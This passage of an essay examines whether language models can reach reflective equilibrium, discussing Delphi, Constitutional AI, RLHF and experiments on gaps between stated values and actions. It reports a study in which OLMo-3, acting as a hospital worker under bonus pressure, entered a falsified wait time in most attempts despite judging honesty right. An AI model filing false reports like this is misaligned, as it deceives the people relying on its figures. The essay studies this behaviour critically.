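The journal version reports two attempts to add the missing principles. In the first, Jiang and colleagues collected questions that the public demo had got wrong, paid crowdworkers to judge them, and trained an improved model called Delphi+. The error rate on the human rights statements fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. The principle that everyone has these rights influenced which extra cases the researchers chose, but they did not give it to the model as a principle.

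The second addition comes closer to reflective equilibrium. The hybrid system breaks a situation into parts, paraphrases it, and collects Delphi's judgment of each version. It also applies ten rules, such as one against killing, based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. It then identifies where one of the resulting judgments implies or contradicts another, treats these relations as constraints, and searches for the set of judgments that violates the fewest.

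In one example, Delphi judges "shooting a bear to save your child" negatively but gives a neutral answer to "defending your child by shooting a bear", which means the same. The hybrid system judges both neutral, overturning one of Delphi's verdicts because of its other judgments. Like Thagard's coherence networks, it can give up any single judgment to make the whole fit together better. But researchers chose the ten rules in advance, and a rule that is overridden in one case stays the same for the next.

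### Training a model as wide reflective equilibrium

Newer language models can state a principle, apply it to a case and rewrite either on request. Companies train these models to try to make their behaviour fit human values, which is called alignment. Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that this training already resembles the wide method.

Two training techniques matter most for the comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the first model toward answers the second scores highly. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. It then trains on preferences that another model produced by applying the same list.

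| Part of the method | What Brophy matches to it |
|---|---|
| Initial judgments | Unfiltered text from the internet, books and code |
| Considered judgments | People's rankings of answers, hand-picked examples, first drafts of a constitution |
| Principles | The constitution, the objectives used in training, the tendencies of the trained model |
| Background theories | Ethics, law and science, and also constitutions, system prompts and reward models |
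| Equilibrium | A stable and defensible set of principles for the model's behaviour |

The constitution appears in three of these rows. This violates Daniels's independence constraint, because a principle against helping with wrongdoing gains no support from agreeing with itself. The scientific and legal knowledge in the same row could be independent, but someone would have to show that it had changed a principle or a judgment.

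Rankings also correspond only loosely to considered judgments. Brophy treats designers' and labellers' selection of data as the counterpart of Rawls's conditions on the judge, and warns that their feedback can be biased. But a person who ranks one answer above another may be responding to its tone or length, and the ranking doesn't record whether she had any moral conviction about it.

Brophy acknowledges that the comparison fails on revision. In Constitutional AI as he describes it, the constitution is fixed, so when an answer conflicts with a principle, the answer changes. MedEthEx does the reverse, revising its principle to fit the judgments, so neither system adjusts both. To make the adjustment mutual, he proposes software that measures how well a model's judgments, its constitution and various ethical theories fit together. If conflicts persisted, people would review the constitution.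 The software would warn people about such conflicts, which GenEth does not do, but no experiment has tested the proposal.

Developers could study a model's answers and rewrite the constitution before training the next model. That would be real two-way adjustment, but the developers would be doing it. Brophy accepts that "designers, not the model, perform genuine reflective critique". On this reading, his account is mainly advice to companies about how to justify the values they train into their products. The advice seems sound, but the account doesn't show that a trained model carries out the method.

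Brophy also lists MedEthEx among hand-coded systems that apply rules from the top down, although it learned its rule from cases.

### Reflection shared between a person and a program

*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) gives the person a role from the start. It adapts an engineering control loop in which a system monitors events, analyses them, plans a change and carries it out, drawing on a shared store of knowledge. In the adapted version, the store contains the three elements of wide reflective equilibrium. Principles might be stored as rules or measurable indicators, and judgments as a dataset of acceptable past decisions. Either the person or the program can flag a problem, but the person makes the final decision.

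Their example is a hypothetical assistant for someone who wants to negotiate fairly. The assistant offers three principles of fairness: shares in proportion to what each side put in, equal benefit, or more for the side in greater need. The user is better off than the other party and chooses need. During the negotiation, the other party rejects an offer that favours him, and the assistant suggests that he is aiming at equal benefit. The user talks to him and learns that he finds an unequal deal unacceptable and that she has hurt his pride. She adds a side job that he can do for her, so the deal satisfies both principles.

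Unlike GenEth, the assistant usefully presents rival principles before the user commits to one, then gives her evidence that somebody rejects her choice. But she never decides whether need or equality is the better account of fairness. Instead, she changes the deal until the question no longer matters. That is often the wisest thing to do in a negotiation, but a doctor whose patient refuses to take his tablets doesn't have that option and must either press the patient or leave him alone.

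Jonker and colleagues don't report a trial of the assistant. Their division of labour is still a sensible answer to the worry about whose equilibrium it is, since the program supplies information and objections while the user decides what to accept. Whether a language model would work well in this role depends on how stable its judgments are and what makes them change.

### Do a model's principles predict its verdicts?

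Several experiments have compared the values models state with the actions they choose. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) asked six language models how far they agreed with a value, such as social power, in a particular setting, such as health care in Nigeria, and then had them choose between actions that expressed the value and actions that went against it. The stated values predicted the choices poorly, and the size of the mismatch varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

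*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The values a model stated only weakly matched the values behind its choices. The same was true of the 47 people in the study, so this gap doesn't distinguish models from people. But it means that a model's description of its own values can't reliably replace a rule learned from its verdicts.

Both experiments concern broad values, and a person can value both security and freedom without having a rule for choosing between them. A principle like the one MedEthEx learned, by contrast, makes a definite prediction about each case. The closest design seems to be a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues, which Reblitz-Richardson includes in a survey of related work. The experiment checks a model's forced choice between two options against the principle the model itself stated.

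Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, used verdicts about particular cases instead. He wrote two versions of each of 248 scenarios with help from Claude and GPT models. In one version, the model judges which option a character should choose, and in the other it acts as that character. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, depends on getting the average below 30. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when asked to act as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

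Across the scenarios that passed his screening, OLMo-3 chose the action it had judged wrong about one time in five, more often than when he removed the pressure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed a gap. The test detected no gap in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. These models are small and much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, so the rates may not carry over to those. The design also treated judging and acting differently, since the models reasoned before they judged but had to act immediately, with a single letter.

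When Reblitz-Richardson had OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reason about the stakes before acting, the models' choices moved back toward their own judgments. Equally long reasoning about a non-moral task didn't shift the choices as much, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter.

He then tried cases in which following a written rule would harm someone absent. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B toward the rule, about as strongly as before. In Llama-3.1 the effect shrank to about a seventh of its earlier size, and the model tended to contact the person who could approve an exception. A person seeking reflective equilibrium would treat the harm as a reason to doubt the rule, though she might still follow it, because rules about approval exist partly to restrain people who are sure they know better. OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B gave no sign that the harm weakened the rule's influence on them.

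### Would a changed verdict stay changed?

None of these experiments tests the step that MedEthEx lacks. A direct test would show a model a conflict between its own principle and verdict, let it revise either one, and then check whether the revision carried over to new cases. Such a test may exist, since new work on models' moral judgments appears almost every month.

Any such test would need a careful baseline, because models change their verdicts for much weaker reasons. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 129,156 judgments by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. When asked the same question again, the models changed their verdicts 4 to 13 per cent of the time. Superficial changes to the text reversed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is within that range. Telling the same story from another person's point of view reversed 24.3 per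 cent. Most reversals were in morally ambiguous cases.

If a model changes one verdict in ten after seeing that those verdicts conflict with a principle, then on these figures it might have changed as many if simply asked again. Even a rate of one in four might result only from a change in how the question presents the story.

A better design could use cases like that of the man with the tablets. Researchers could first ask a model for its verdicts on a range of refusals, each in a separate conversation, and then for the principle behind them. Suppose the principle requires the doctor to press the man over a few days of slight discomfort, but the model's verdict is to leave him alone. The researchers would argue for the principle in some runs, argue for the verdict in others, and only point out the conflict in the rest. If the model agrees with them equally often whichever side they argue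 for, it is following the prompt. The researchers should also include bad arguments, such as an appeal to the patient's surname, which ought to have no effect.

Next they would present new cases. If the model's revised principle treats slight discomfort as too small a harm to justify a second attempt to change a patient's mind, the model should also accept a patient's refusal of a cream for a mild rash. It should still have the doctor press the man who will probably have a stroke. MedEthEx would get the stroke case wrong, so this would be a real test of whether the model can apply its revision correctly.

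The experiment would be cheap. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five leading models with and without extended reasoning. Its 3,000 queries cost about $30 and took about an hour.

Even if a model successfully revises a verdict within one conversation, the revision may not last. A conversation doesn't ordinarily change the model's trained weights, so the next one may begin with the old verdict, whereas a person who withdraws a verdict normally continues to reject it. Developers can narrow this difference by giving the model a memory of earlier conversations or by training it on the revised verdicts. But if they train it further, someone has to choose which revisions to keep, and that person does part of the reflection.

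### Is it revision for reasons?

When asked to resolve the conflict in the tablets case, a language model can produce every response that the Andersons' programs leave to the ethicist. It can withdraw the verdict, amend the principle or propose a finer scale of harm. So language models can think up a new distinction and put it into words, which Beisbart and colleagues' model cannot do.

A model can produce the words of a revision without revising for a reason. If a doctor says she changed her mind because the discomfort was slight, we expect that she would not have changed it had the discomfort been severe. Researchers can apply the same standard to a model without settling what goes on inside it. They can change the fact it cites and see whether its verdict changes, then change a fact it treats as irrelevant and see whether the verdict stays the same.

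Brophy doubts such explanations. He describes them as made up after the fact and points out that a model's internal workings are largely opaque, whereas wide reflective equilibrium ideally involves reasoning that others can inspect. The results on point of view partly support his doubt, because a model that reverses its verdict when someone else narrates the story is responding to something unlikely to appear in its explanation.

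In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, however, reasoning about the moral stakes changed what two models did, compared with other reasoning of equal length. People are also a weak standard of comparison, since the order and wording of cases sway professional philosophers too. It seems fair to ask how often a model's stated reasons are its real ones, but unfair to demand that they always are, since nobody can pass that test. There is no good measurement of how often they are for revisions of moral verdicts yet.

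### Arguments from outside the cases

Language models seem strongest at supplying background theories and rival principles. A researcher could give a model the four MedEthEx verdicts and ask for several rules that fit them, a case where the rules would lead to different verdicts, and the best argument for each rule. The model could also draw on Hooker and Kim's theory of autonomy, or on research on denial in gravely ill patients.

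The source of an argument doesn't matter much for the doctor. She can assess a model's objection as she would a colleague's, and in both cases she has to check the factual claims.

It is harder to say whether the model's theories support its own verdicts, because both come from the same training text. If a theory of autonomy appears in thousands of documents next to the verdict that a doctor should respect a religious refusal, the model may have learned the two together, and their agreement would then add little support. A defender can reply that people also absorb both from one upbringing, and that Daniels's constraint concerns which judgments support a theory, not how someone came to believe it. That is right, but a person can at least try to identify the judgments that support her theory and check whether she would keep it without them. A model can write such an account too, but its value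 depends on the same unmeasured link between the model's stated reasons and its verdicts.

Consulting several models may not widen the search very much. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the ten models' value-based choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Brophy suggests assigning different moral outlooks to different models, such as deontology and consequentialism, and having them argue. This should produce more variety if each model can keep to its assigned outlook. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a way to test whether models can do this, by holding the ethical stance fixed while making small changes to the scenario.

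### Could a model endorse a principle?

A model might revise its verdicts for good reasons and still not endorse anything. Brophy holds that current models endorse nothing, because their judgments are outputs rather than beliefs and their principles are network settings rather than commitments. He thinks reflective equilibrium is a method for conscious, autonomous agents, and that these models have no experiences or ends of their own. If he is right, better reasoning won't bring them to reflective equilibrium, because there is no conscious agent to accept the result.

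A doctor who endorses a principle uses it in new cases, defends it against bad objections, gives it up in the face of good ones and acts on it when that is inconvenient. On the opposing view, believing a principle consists in being disposed to do these things, so a model believes it to the extent that it has these dispositions, whether or not it is conscious. Unlike MedEthEx, a language model can also reject a principle that someone presents to it for the first time.

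The experiments bear on this second view, though not on Brophy's. A model that judges it wrong to file a false report and then files one holds that judgment only weakly, but it may still endorse it, just as a doctor who stays silent about an error to protect her job can still believe she should report it. Frequent reversals when only the narrator has changed are harder to reconcile with endorsement than an occasional lapse under pressure.

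One of Reblitz-Richardson's comparisons makes it harder to credit a model with commitments of its own. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 started from the same trained weights, and two organisations then trained them further in different ways. Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's version, acted against its own judgment often enough for the test to detect. Whether a model lived up to its verdicts therefore depended on how its developers chose to train it. Upbringing has a similar influence on people, and we don't usually conclude that their principles belong to their parents. But people can later examine what they were taught and permanently reject some of it, and no experiment described here shows a model doing that.
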